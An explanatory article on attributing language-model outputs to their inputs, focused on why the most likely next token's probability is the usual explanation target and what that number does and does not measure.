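# Explaining a language model through the probability of its next token

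## What does a language model output, and what does an explanation method do with it?

A language model is a computer program that takes a passage of text and computes the probability that each unit in a fixed vocabulary comes next. Chat assistants, coding tools and other text generators write by repeating that computation and adding one unit at a time. Attribution is one way to explain a model's output. It gives each part of the input a score for how much that part contributed to the output. Researchers developed most attribution methods for classifiers, which sort an input into one of a few categories, and later applied them to text generators. The methods divide a single number among the parts of the input. In work on language models, that number is often the probability of the most likely next unit.

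### From a prompt to a next token

Jurafsky and Martin (2026) use the prompt "So long and thanks for" as an example in their textbook, *Speech and Language Processing*. Before the model processes the prompt, a separate program called the tokenizer splits it into tokens, the units that the model reads and writes. A token can be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, point out that this step determines how data will appear to a model before the model has seen any of it. Short common words like the five in this prompt usually get one token each, but longer words may be split. Miglani, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models*, give the example of "spending", which a tokenizer can split into "sp" and "ending".

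The vocabulary is large. *Solar Open Technical Report* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists 200,019 tokens for gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, and *Universal Byte-Level Encoding* (2026) gives 248,044 for Qwen 3.6.

The model replaces each token with a list of numbers, the token's embedding. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the next steps in a transformer, the design behind most current language models. A stack of layers updates the list at each position by mixing in information from earlier positions and by transforming each list on its own. After the last layer, the model multiplies the list at the final position, here "for", by a matrix with one column for every token in the vocabulary, which gives each token a raw score called a logit. For gpt-oss, this produces 200,019 logits after a five-word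 prompt.

Logits can be any real number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{V} e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$ and $V$ is the vocabulary size. The exponential makes every score positive, and dividing by the total makes the scores sum to one. In the textbook's illustration, the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The book doesn't give the logits, but if the vocabulary held only these four words, logits of about 1.70, 1.42, 0.63 and 0 would produce these probabilities. Their exponentials are about 5.5, 4.125, 1.875 and 1, which sum to 12.5, and 5.5 divided by 12.5 is 0.44.

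Adding the same constant to every logit does not change the probabilities, because the constant cancels in the formula. Each probability depends on every logit through the denominator, so raising the logit of "the" lowers the probability of "all" even if the logit of "all" stays the same.

### Picking a token, and then another

So far the model has produced a list of probabilities and no text. A decoding rule then picks a token from the list. Greedy decoding takes the token with the highest probability, which here is "all". Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so "all" has a 44% chance of being picked and "that" has an 8% chance.

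Programs usually adjust the distribution before sampling from it. One adjustment is temperature, in which the program divides every logit by a number $t$ before applying the softmax.

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/t}}{\sum_{j=1}^{V} e^{z_j/t}}$$

A temperature below 1 shifts probability towards the most probable tokens, and sampling approaches greedy decoding as $t$ approaches zero. A temperature above 1 flattens the distribution. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling. It keeps the fewest top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold $p$, discards the others, and rescales the kept probabilities to sum to one. With a threshold of 0.90, "all" and "the" are not enough because their probabilities add up to 0.77. Adding "your" brings the total to 0.92, so top-p sampling keeps those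 three tokens and discards "that".

| Token | Logit | Probability | At temperature 0.5 | At temperature 2 | Top-p, threshold 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1.70 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| the | 1.42 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| your | 0.63 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| that | 0 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0 |

Ranking the tokens is not enough to produce good text. Holtzman and colleagues ran GPT-2 Large, a model from 2019, with beam search, which keeps several candidate continuations and looks for the one with the highest overall probability. The text fell into loops, at one point repeating the name of a Mexican university. Plain sampling drifted into nonsense instead. They attributed this to the tail of the distribution, tens of thousands of tokens that are each very improbable but together get picked too often. The softmax never returns exactly zero, so a real model leaves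 some probability on every token. A fixed cut-off, such as the 40 most likely tokens, handles this badly because hundreds of continuations are reasonable in some contexts and only one or two in others. Top-p adapts the number of tokens it keeps to the shape of the distribution.

The decoding rule complicates explaining the output because the token it selects may not be the most probable one. In the textbook's example, plain sampling selects a token other than the top one 56% of the time. The rule also affects the probability one might report. The probability of "all" is 0.44 before the adjustments and 0.58 or 0.48 after them, though the model's logits are the same in all three cases.

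Once the rule has picked a token, the program appends it to the input and runs the model again, now on "So long and thanks for all". The cycle repeats until the rule picks a special token that marks the end of the sequence, as *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022) describes, or until the text reaches a length limit. From the second step on, each prediction depends on both the prompt, which a person wrote, and the generated prefix, which the model produced.

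This step-by-step procedure also fixes the probability of a whole response. Write $x$ for the prompt and $y_1, \dots, y_T$ for the tokens of the response. The chain rule of probability gives

$$P(y_1, \dots, y_T \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Each factor on the right is an ordinary next-token probability, read off the model's softmax at one step. Jurafsky and Martin use the question of who wrote *The Origin of Species*, which a model might answer with "Charles" and then "Darwin". If "Charles" had a probability of 0.80 and "Darwin", given "Charles", had 0.95 (invented figures), the two-token answer would have a probability of 0.76. Products of many such factors shrink fast: a hundred tokens at 0.90 each come to about 0.00003. People therefore mostly work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum, the sequence log-probability:

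$$\log P(y_1, \dots, y_T \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

The factorisation also shows that greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at each step, does not in general find the most probable response. Suppose that the most probable word after "all" had a probability of 0.30 and the most probable word after "the" had 0.90. Greedy decoding would start with "all" and produce a pair with a probability of 0.13, while the pair that starts with "the" has a probability of 0.30. Finding the most probable sequence would mean searching an enormous tree of possible sequences, which Holtzman and colleagues note is not tractable for transformers.

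### Turning a number into scores for the input

Miglani and colleagues added language-model support to Captum, an open-source library of explanation methods. They define attribution for a function $f$ that takes an input with $d$ features and returns one real number, the explanation target. An attribution method takes $f$ and a particular input $x$ and returns $d$ scores $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_d$, one per feature. The analyst decides whether a feature is a token, a word, a phrase or a whole sentence.

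Most methods also need a baseline, a reference input that represents the absence of the features. It might be an empty string, a neutral word in place of each real one, or an embedding of zeros.

**Ablation** is the simplest of the methods. Remove feature $i$, or replace it with its baseline, and see how far the target falls:

$$\phi_i = f(x) - f(x \text{ without } i)$$

In another invented example, a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.60 after "The capital of France is". Removing "France" lowers that probability to 0.20, so "France" scores 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40. A word scores zero if removing it makes no difference, and gets a negative score if removing it raises the probability of "Paris". Ablation only requires running the model on altered inputs and reading the target, so it can be done without access to the model's internals.

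Deleting "France" leaves "The capital of is", which is not grammatical English. The training data probably contained few sentences like it, so part of the drop may come from the broken grammar rather than the loss of "France". Replacing "France" with "Italy" keeps the sentence grammatical, but the probability of "Paris" might then fall to 0.01, giving a score of 0.59. Both scores are correct, but they measure the word against different baselines. Miglani and colleagues recommend replacements that keep the text natural, such as swapping one city for another. They also recommend treating "Palm Coast" as one unit, because changing "Palm" alone produces a Florida city that does not exist. *ReAGent* (Zhao and Shan, 2024) automates the replacement. It repeatedly picks 30 per cent of the context tokens at random, replaces them with words that a second language model (RoBERTa) predicts for those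 positions, and adjusts the scores according to how much the probability of the target token falls.

A deeper weakness is that ablation changes one feature at a time. Suppose that in "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris, the capital of", the model gives "France" a probability of 0.60 as long as either "Eiffel Tower" or "Paris" is present, and 0.20 when both are removed. Removing either one alone changes nothing, so each scores zero, even though removing both lowers the probability by 0.40.

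**Shapley values** deal with this by trying features in combination. The idea comes from cooperative game theory, where it serves to divide a payout among players who earned it jointly. Start from the baseline, add the features one by one in some order, and credit each with the change in the target at the moment it enters. Then average over all possible orders. As a formula, with $D$ for the set of all $d$ features and $x_S$ for the input in which only the features in $S$ are present,

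$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[f(x_{S \cup \{i\}}) - f(x_S)\bigr]$$

In the Eiffel Tower case, the two features can be added in two orders. In either order, the first feature added raises the probability from 0.20 to 0.60 and is credited with 0.40, and the second is credited with 0. Each feature's score is its average over both orders, 0.20, and the two scores add up to the 0.40 that ablation missed.

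The scores add up, a general property that Lundberg and Lee (2017) call local accuracy in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They prove that Shapley values are the only additive scores that have this property and meet two further requirements: an absent feature must score zero, and a feature's score must not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before. SHAP, their version for machine learning, is one of the best-known attribution methods.

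Computing exact Shapley values requires the target for every subset of the features, which for a prompt of 20 words means 1,048,576 runs of the model. Practical versions sample only some of the orders in which features can be added. In *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024) instead combine each unit only with its near neighbours in the text, so the number of runs grows in proportion to the number of units. A related method, LIME, also runs the model on many altered inputs, then fits a linear formula to the results and uses its coefficients as the scores.

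**Gradient methods** avoid rerunning the model on altered text. A gradient measures how fast the target changes when one nudges an input slightly. Nobody can nudge a word slightly, but one can nudge its embedding, and so these methods work on embeddings and combine the results into one score per token. The plain version takes the length of the gradient at token $i$, whose embedding is $x_i$:

$$\phi_i = \lVert \nabla_{x_i} f(x) \rVert$$

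A length is never negative, so this score shows how sensitive the target is to a token but cannot show whether the token pushed it up or down. Gradient-times-input gives a signed score by multiplying the gradient with the embedding, entry by entry, and summing:

$$\phi_i = \nabla_{x_i} f(x) \cdot x_i$$

This product is a rough estimate of the effect of an ablation. If the model were linear, the product would equal the drop in the target from setting the embedding to zero. A single backward pass gives the scores for all tokens, but it requires the model's weights, which companies that sell access to a model over the internet mostly do not share.

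Language models are far from linear, so the guess can be badly wrong. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this with a function of one variable that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat afterwards. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so both gradient scores are zero, even though moving $x$ from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

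Their remedy, **Integrated Gradients**, collects gradients along the whole way from the baseline to the input. With $x'$ for the baseline,

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In their example the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second half. The average is 0.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, exactly the change in the output. This holds generally and has a name, completeness:

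$$\sum_i \phi_i = f(x) - f(x')$$

The scores sum to the target's value at the real input minus its value at the baseline. If the probability of a token is 0.60 with the prompt and 0.05 at the baseline, the scores of all the input tokens sum to 0.55. In practice, a program approximates the integral with a sum over a finite number of steps, which takes 20 to 300 runs according to Sundararajan and colleagues.

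Completeness does not determine how the total is divided among the inputs. Integrated Gradients attributions and Shapley values both sum to the change from the baseline, but they can divide it differently. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with a function that returns the smaller of two inputs. With a baseline of (0, 0) and actual inputs of (1, 3), Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first input, because it is smaller everywhere along the path. Shapley values split the credit equally, because neither input raises the minimum without the other. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective". They also argued that Integrated Gradients is the only method of its kind that treats interchangeable inputs alike, but *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that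 later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims.

Completeness can also fail on a real language model. The proof assumes a function smooth enough for calculus, and the path between embeddings runs through points that correspond to no actual word. In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) tested Integrated Gradients on OLMoE-1B-7B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of many sub-networks. The choice of sub-networks can change abruptly along the path, and gradients do not capture such jumps. Over 60 questions, the median gap between the sum of the scores and the true change was 56 per cent of that change with 20 steps, 121 per cent with 50 and 47 per cent with 200. When Nguyen froze the choice of sub-networks, the gap fell to 37 per cent with 50 steps and 17 per cent with 200. Two other mixture-of-experts models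 behaved broadly similarly in pilot runs. Anyone who uses Integrated Gradients can easily check completeness by computing both sides of the equation, and skipping this check seems unwise on a model of this type.

### One number out of millions

Every formula above uses the same function $f$, which returns one number. Monteiro Paes and colleagues make this requirement explicit and coin the word "scalarizer" for a function that turns generated text into a number that an attribution method can use. For a classifier, the obvious choice is the score of the category it chose. A language model with the vocabulary of gpt-oss, by contrast, computes 200,019 probabilities at every step, or about ten million over a 50-token reply.

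The analyst could explain the probability of one token at one step, then do the same for each token of the reply, as Zhao and Shan do, producing a separate set of scores for each. Other possible targets are the token's logit, the log-probability of the whole reply, and the entropy of the distribution, which measures how evenly the model spreads probability over the vocabulary. Miglani and colleagues note that there are "numerous choices for the appropriate target", and their software accepts a custom function. Ablation, Shapley values and Integrated Gradients work with any of these targets, and their formulas don't determine which one to use.

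## Why is the most likely next token so often the thing explained?

Developers of attribution methods for classifiers rarely had to discuss which output to explain. A sentiment classifier scores the labels "positive" and "negative" for a film review and returns the one with the higher score, so an explanation divides that label's score among the words of the review. Researchers who moved on to language models kept this approach, treating the vocabulary as a very long list of labels and the top token as the predicted label.

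### From class labels to tokens

Early research on explanations largely overlooked text generators. *Inseq* (2023), which presents a software library of the same name, attributes this partly to a lack of tools.

A classifier and a language model usually end the same way, with one raw score per option and a softmax, so it is a small step from explaining labels to explaining tokens. *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs*, a Mindful Modeler newsletter post, describes a language model as a classifier. In its example, a model given the prompt "Is this the Krusty Krab?" assigns "No" a probability of about 36 per cent, more than any other token. With "No" as the class to explain, Shapley values work as they would for any classifier with many categories.

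*Text to Multiclass Explanation*, a worked example from the SHAP software library, also treats next-word prediction as classification, as its title indicates. GPT-2 continues the prompt "In a shocking finding, scientists discovered a herd of unicorns living in a", and each of the 100 most probable next words becomes a separate class. The most probable is "cave". Its score, given in log-odds (the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$), rises from −12.57 with the prompt masked to −2.91 with the whole prompt, which is a probability of about 5 per cent. The final "a" accounts for 4.80 of that rise and the "in" before it for 2.87, while the two pieces of "unicorns" together add 1.20.

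Other researchers built the top token into their definitions. Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2024), in *SYNTAXSHAP*, set up the problem for a response of $m$ tokens and then restrict it to $m = 1$. Shapley-style methods need a value function, which assigns a number to each combination of words. Theirs is the probability of the top token:

$$v(S) = f_{\hat{y}}(S), \qquad \hat{y} = \arg\max_{y} f_y(x)$$

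Here $f_y(S)$ is the probability the model assigns to token $y$ when it sees only the words in $S$. The full prompt $x$ determines $\hat{y}$, which stays fixed as $S$ changes. If the model predicts "wife" from the full prompt but "dog" from half of it, the method still tracks the probability of "wife".

Instead of every subset of the words, SyntaxShap uses only those that fit the sentence's dependency tree, a diagram in which each word hangs from the word it grammatically depends on. A word's score is its average effect over the $N_i$ subsets that the tree allows for it:

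$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{N_i} \sum_{S} \bigl[f_{\hat{y}}(S \cup \{x_i\}) - f_{\hat{y}}(S)\bigr]$$

In the invented prompt "The husband loves his", a parser might put "loves" at the top of the tree, "husband" and "his" one level down, and "The" below "husband". The method then adds "husband" to only three subsets of the other words (the empty prompt, "loves" and "loves his"), whereas ordinary Shapley values would use all eight. It skips every subset that contains "The", because "The" is lower in the tree than "husband". Amara and colleagues acknowledge that, with fewer subsets, the scores no longer have to add up to the total change in probability.

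*Noiser* (Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues, 2025) uses the top token both to set the amount of noise and to score the input tokens. The method adds random noise to the embedding of one input token at a time and searches for the largest amount that leaves the top token in first place. It then adds the smallest of these amounts to each input token's embedding in turn, and scores that input token by how far the top token's probability falls.

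By October 2025, the convention had appeared in a survey's formal definitions. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) defines the model as a function from prompts to outputs, and the output space as "the token with the highest probability". It then describes an explanation in the manner of LIME. Taken literally, the definition is incomplete, because LIME's linear formula can approximate a number but not a word. Using LIME therefore requires replacing the word with a number. The word's probability is the obvious candidate, but the definition doesn't specify which number to use.

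### What the software explains by default

Many users will meet the convention as a default setting, and the defaults vary more than the papers do.

The Inseq tutorial *Custom Attribution Targets for Contrastive Attribution* gives next-token probability as the library's default target and calls this "a fairly standard practice". Inseq's source code had the same default in September 2025. The tutorial defends the default by saying that most studies explain logits and that the softmax does not affect the attribution scores, but it can. A word that raises every logit by the same amount raises the top token's logit without changing its probability. Inseq explains whichever token the text contains at each step, which may not be the top token if the text was sampled.

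Captum explains log-probabilities by default. *LLM Attribution Classes*, its reference page as of March 2026, lists plain probability as an alternative for methods that rerun the model on altered prompts, but lists only log-probabilities for gradient methods. If the user supplies no response, the model generates one, up to 25 tokens long, with sampling switched off. Miglani and colleagues call this the most likely decoded sequence, but it is produced by greedy decoding, which picks the most likely token at each step and may not produce the most probable sequence overall.

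The SHAP library uses log-odds. In June 2026, its wrapper for next-token prediction covered the ten most probable tokens by default, and a separate wrapper scored each token of a generated text. When a model returns only text, as in one of the summarisation examples in SHAP's *Text to Text Explanation*, SHAP approximates the missing log-odds with a second model that measures text similarity.

| Tool | Default number | Tokens it explains by default |
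|---|---|---|
| Inseq | Probability | Each token of the generated text |
| Captum | Log-probability | A greedy response of up to 25 tokens |
| SHAP, next-token wrapper | Log-odds | The ten most probable next tokens |
| SHAP, text-generation wrapper | Log-odds | Each token of the output text |

These three libraries usually explain the token that the model favours or has produced. Only Inseq explains that token's plain probability by default.

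### How good are the reasons?

One reason to explain the most likely next token is that every prompt has one and finding it takes no human judgement. A researcher can run an attribution method over thousands of prompts without deciding what to explain in each. A contrastive explanation needs somebody to name the foil, the token that the model might have chosen instead. An attribution method also needs a single number to explain, but this is a weaker reason because many other targets would provide one.

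Greedy decoding picks the same token every time, so two people who explain the same prompt start from the same target. This advantage is limited, because a sampled token's probability is just as repeatable once the token is fixed. The scores can still vary because some explanation methods are themselves random. Zhao and Shan average three runs with different random seeds, and Ghasemi Madani and colleagues generate ten noise vectors. If a product samples its replies, the most likely token may also be a word that the user never saw.

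Compute matters a good deal for methods that rerun the model. According to Mindful Modeler, Shapley values for a single token take a couple of hundred model calls or more. With 200 altered prompts, explaining the next token takes 200 forward passes (runs of the model from input to logits), while generating a new 50-token reply to each prompt would take 10,000. A long reply can be explained with less compute by keeping the original reply and measuring its probability under each altered prompt. Captum has an option that does this in one pass per prompt by feeding in the prompt and reply together, though the logits may differ slightly. Explaining the top token therefore takes far less compute than regenerating replies, but not much less than rescoring the original one.

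A probability is also easy to read. It lies between 0 and 1, and a drop from 0.60 to 0.20 makes sense to someone who has never heard of logits. With a large vocabulary, however, it can be too sensitive to be useful. When Zhao and Shan adapted two tests of explanation quality from classifiers, they first treated each token as a label and found that altering the input often removed nearly all of the token's probability. Suppose one alteration lowers a token's probability from 0.60 to 0.01 and another lowers it from 0.60 to 0.0001. The drops are 0.59 and 0.5999, almost the same, although the second alteration leaves the token a hundred times less likely than the first does. Zhao and Shan switched their tests to the Hellinger distance, which compares two probability distributions over the whole vocabulary, but their attribution method still tracks the probability of the one token. Similarly,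 Amara and colleagues used the ten most probable tokens in some of their tests, because several different words could complete most of their sentences.

In 2024, access was another reason. Both of these groups wanted methods for models that people can reach only through a company's interface, and Zhao and Shan noted that such an interface might return probabilities while keeping the weights private. That argument has since weakened. Mindful Modeler reported after GPT-5's release in 2025 that GPT-5 and Claude return no log-probabilities, and that GPT-4 and Gemini return them only for the few most probable tokens. *OpenResponsesTopLogprobs*, a reference page from OpenRouter, which gives access to many companies' models, describes a field for alternative tokens and their log-probabilities, but a particular model may not fill it. Providers can change what they return with each new model, so a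 list from the GPT-5 period is not a reliable guide to the models of late 2026.

A short list of top tokens also causes problems during ablation. Suppose an interface returns five tokens, and "Paris" ranks first for "The capital of France is". If removing "France" pushes "Paris" out of the top five, we know only that its new probability is no higher than the fifth token's. When an interface returns no probabilities, we can still record whether the top token changes, but according to Mindful Modeler, this is likely to give much rougher explanations.

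### Where one token is enough

Explaining the most likely next token is sound when that token carries the whole answer. Miglani and colleagues gave a model a film review and asked for only "Positive" or "Negative". The prompt also contained four sample reviews with their labels. They used Shapley values to measure how each sample affected the answer "Positive", compared with a prompt without samples. All four lowered the model's confidence in that answer, with scores from −0.04 to −0.28. Surprisingly, the largest reduction came from a positive sample, "I loved it, it was an amazing story!" Whether "Positive" is representative of the reply doesn't complicate the interpretation, because it is the entire reply.

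Multiple-choice questions work the same way if the model answers with a letter straight away. If it opens with "The answer is", the most likely first token is "The", and explaining that token would reveal little about the choice of letter.

Fact completion is another good case. Ghasemi Madani and colleagues use prompts such as "LeBron James professionally plays the sport of", where the next word should be "basketball". Their paper and Zhao and Shan's also use a long-range agreement test, in which the model must use a clue from earlier in the text. One prompt mentions a flight to Japan, digresses about a nightmare, and ends just after "the capital", where the next word should be "Tokyo". The experimenter knows in advance that the prediction should depend on "Japan" rather than the nightmare.

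Zhao and Shan keep only the agreement prompts for which the model predicts the same word with and without the digression, so the prediction is consistent but not necessarily correct. Ghasemi Madani and colleagues keep only the fact and agreement prompts that the model completes correctly, so the top token is also the right answer. Amara and colleagues make their prompts by cutting the last token off complete sentences, so a single token can finish the sentence even where several different ones would fit. Much of the evidence for these methods comes from prompts like these, but when a model is asked for a summary or a letter, a single next word rarely matters as much.

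### Longer text, one token at a time

Programs usually explain longer text by repeating the one-token explanation. The program explains the first generated token, appends it to the input, explains the second, and continues to the end of the reply. In Mindful Modeler's example, the question has eight tokens and the reply has six, which gives a grid of 48 scores. Once the generated token "No" is appended to the input, it stays fixed while the method alters the tokens of the original question.

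One could also score the generated tokens. The input would then grow from 8 tokens to 13 over the six steps, raising the number of scores to 63. Inseq includes the generated prefix by default for models that read the prompt and reply as one continuous text. For translation models that read the source sentence separately, it leaves the prefix out unless the user asks for it. According to Inseq's code comments, the scores then misstate the overall importance of the input.

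Inseq's introductory example translates "Hello world, here's the Inseq library!" into French and displays a grid of 156 scores, one for each pair of the 13 source tokens and 12 output tokens. The library rescales the scores for this display so that those for each output token sum to one. This makes it easy to see which source word mattered most for a given output word, but it hides how much the source mattered in total. The column for the exclamation mark therefore looks as well explained as the column for "monde".

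Miglani and colleagues show a smaller grid without that rescaling. Their prompt describes Dave, a lawyer in Palm Coast, Florida, and ends with "His personal interests include". They supplied the continuation "playing golf, hiking, and cooking" and scored five features of the prompt against each of the three interests:

| Feature | Golfing | Hiking | Cooking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dave | 0.47 | −0.26 | −0.45 |
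| Palm Coast | 1.08 | −0.88 | −0.27 |
| FL | 0.61 | −0.36 | −0.35 |
| lawyer | 0.76 | −0.20 | 0.03 |
| His | 0.22 | −0.07 | −0.26 |

Each column explains one interest, given the words before it. Miglani and colleagues point out that the male name and pronoun favour golf and count against cooking, which may reflect a bias in the model. Each row follows one feature through the reply, and summarising a row can lose information. "Palm Coast" has the largest score in the grid, 1.08 for golf, but its three scores sum to −0.07, which on its own would suggest that the city hardly mattered.

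## What does the probability of the top token measure?

The probability of the top token is the model's probability that this token comes next, given the exact text before it. In symbols, with $v$ running over every token in the vocabulary,

$$p_{\text{top}}(x) = \max_{v} P(y_1 = v \mid x)$$

For a chat model, the "exact text" includes the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's own, and moving text across that boundary changes the probabilities. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, gave six models multiple-choice questions with a proposed answer, asked whether the answer was correct, and measured the probability of the token "True". On average, that probability was 15.8 percentage points higher when the proposed answer was in the model's own turn than when it was in the user's message.

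A top-token probability of 0.35 for "No" therefore applies to one position in one text. It is easily confused with broader quantities that can have very different values: the model's confidence in a negative answer, the probability of the most likely reply, the chance that "No" is correct, and the share of users who will see "No".

### Several words for one meaning

Suppose a model is asked a yes-or-no question and assigns a probability of 0.30 to "Yes", 0.15 to "Yeah", 0.10 to "Yep", 0.35 to "No" and 0.10 to all other tokens combined. The top token is "No", even though the model is more likely to answer yes, because the 0.55 probability of yes is split across three tokens.

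This affects explanations too. Suppose a prompt opens with "hey" and the model gives "Yeah" a probability of 0.40 and "Yes" 0.25. Without "hey", it gives "Yeah" 0.05 and "Yes" 0.60. Ablation gives "hey" a score of 0.40 − 0.05 = 0.35 for the top token, "Yeah". The probability of an affirmative is 0.65 with or without "hey", so this high score reflects a change in the reply's tone rather than its content. If the target were the total probability of the affirmative tokens, "hey" would score zero.

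Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named the underlying problem in *Surface Form Competition*. Probabilities sum to one, so different strings for the same idea take probability from each other. Their leading example is the question "A human wants to submerge himself in water, what should he use?", with the options coffee cup, whirlpool bath, cup and puddle. "Whirlpool bath" is the only sensible option, but a language model also assigns probability to "Bathtub", a good answer that is not listed. Little probability remains for "whirlpool bath", which is also a rare phrase.

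Their correction divides the probability of each option by its probability after a short generic prompt, such as "? the answer is:".

$$\text{score}(y) = \frac{P(y \mid x)}{P(y \mid x_{\text{domain}})}$$

With this correction, an option scores well if the question makes it much more likely than it would otherwise be, even if the phrase is rare. Holtzman and colleagues compared this score with the raw probability and other scoring rules on 16 sets of multiple-choice questions, using GPT-2 and GPT-3 models. With the largest GPT-3, accuracy rose from 33.2 to 58.0 per cent on OpenBookQA (science questions) and from 61.0 to 66.7 per cent on CommonsenseQA. But on the easier half of ARC, a set of school science questions, the correction lowered accuracy from 73.5 to 63.3 per cent. They suspect that many correct answers there are stock phrases, which a raw probability favours.

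To check that competition between wordings was the cause, they reversed some of the questions. In one original question, the model had to pick the more likely reason for a bar closing. In the reversed version, the model read each reason first, and the test compared the probability of "the bar closed" after each. The scored string was then always the same, so different wordings no longer competed. In the original direction, "it was 3 AM" had a log-probability of about −16 and "it was 3:30AM" about −20. If those are natural logarithms, the first is about 55 times as probable as the second, although the two are equally good reasons. In the reversed version, "the bar closed" had a log-probability of about −12 after either reason.

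This example is more convincing than the totals. If competing wordings were the main limit on raw probability's accuracy, that accuracy should rise on the reversed questions. It rose for only four of the eight model sizes, and for the largest it fell from 85.2 to 83.6 per cent. The reversed sentences read less naturally, which may hide part of the effect.

*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that competition between wordings cannot change the prediction if the total probability of all strings outside the answer list is smaller than the gap between the top two answers. In the example above, where the listed answers are "Yes" and "No", the gap is 0.05 and the other strings hold 0.35, so competition could change the prediction. If a model gives "Positive" 0.90 and "Negative" 0.06 for a film review, the gap is 0.84 and the other strings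 hold only 0.04, so no regrouping of synonyms could put "Negative" ahead.

A second line of work measures uncertainty over meanings directly. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced semantic entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads probability over meanings instead of wordings. Suppose a model answers "What is the capital of France?" with "Paris" at 0.5, "Rome" at 0.4 and "London" at 0.1. The entropy is 0.94. If the second answer is "It's Paris" instead of "Rome", ordinary entropy is still 0.94, although the model is now fairly sure of its answer. Semantic entropy first adds up the probabilities of all answers $s$ that share a meaning $c$:

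$$SE(x) = -\sum_{c} p(c \mid x)\,\log p(c \mid x), \qquad p(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} p(s \mid x)$$

The two Paris answers now count as one outcome with a probability of 0.9, and the entropy falls to 0.33.

The method samples several answers to a question and uses a smaller model to group those that mean the same thing. Two answers are grouped together if each implies the other in the context of the question. Kuhn and colleagues sampled ten answers per question from OPT, a family of open models with up to 30 billion parameters, on about 8,000 questions from each of two datasets. On the trivia questions, the samples contained 1.89 distinct meanings on average when the model answered correctly and 3.89 when it did not.

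They scored semantic entropy by AUROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more uncertain than a randomly chosen right one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Semantic entropy reached 0.83 on the trivia questions and 0.77 on CoQA, where the model answers from a supporting passage. They counted an answer as correct if it overlapped moderately with the reference text. This test is lenient, but stricter ones gave similar results.

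*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen et al., 2024) repeated the comparison with six chat models, five datasets and sentence-length answers. Over the 30 combinations, semantic entropy averaged an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over the exact wordings. The grouping step can make mistakes. It treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers about a television launch, so the method flagged a correct reply as doubtful. The method also misses consistent errors, because a model that gives the same false answer ten times has a semantic entropy of zero.

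Both papers compare meanings with whole word sequences, so neither tests the probability of the top token on its own. But if the probability of a full sentence reflects doubt about both the facts and the phrasing, the probability of its first token must often do the same.

### The first token and the answer that follows

The probability of a first token is also a total over everything that could come after it. Write $r$ for any possible remainder of the reply:

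$$P(y_1 = A \mid x) = \sum_{r} P(A, r \mid x)$$

The most likely first token doesn't always begin the most likely reply. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of France and gives "The" a probability of 0.6 and "Paris" 0.4 as the first token. If the most likely continuation of "The" has a probability of 0.3, that full reply has a probability of 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. If the model stops after "Paris" with a probability of 0.9, the one-word reply has a probability of 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36.

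"The" ranks first because many possible replies start with it, such as "The capital of France is", "The answer is" and "The French capital is". Explaining its probability of 0.6 would show which parts of the prompt make a full sentence likely, but little about why the model's answer is Paris.

Chat models make this problem worse because they often open with a pleasantry or a refusal. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) measured how often the first token misrepresents the answer. They gave multiple-choice questions to six chat models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families and noted which option letter had the highest probability as the first token. They then let the model write its reply with greedy decoding and used a trained classifier to identify the option it chose. They asked every question ten times, with the options in a different order each time.

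On 414 opinion-survey questions, the two methods disagreed in 66.2 per cent of cases for the smallest Llama 2 model and 13.3 per cent for the largest. The results on MMLU, a set of exam questions from 57 subjects, were as follows.

| Model | Disagreement | Accuracy, written answer | Accuracy, first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
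| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
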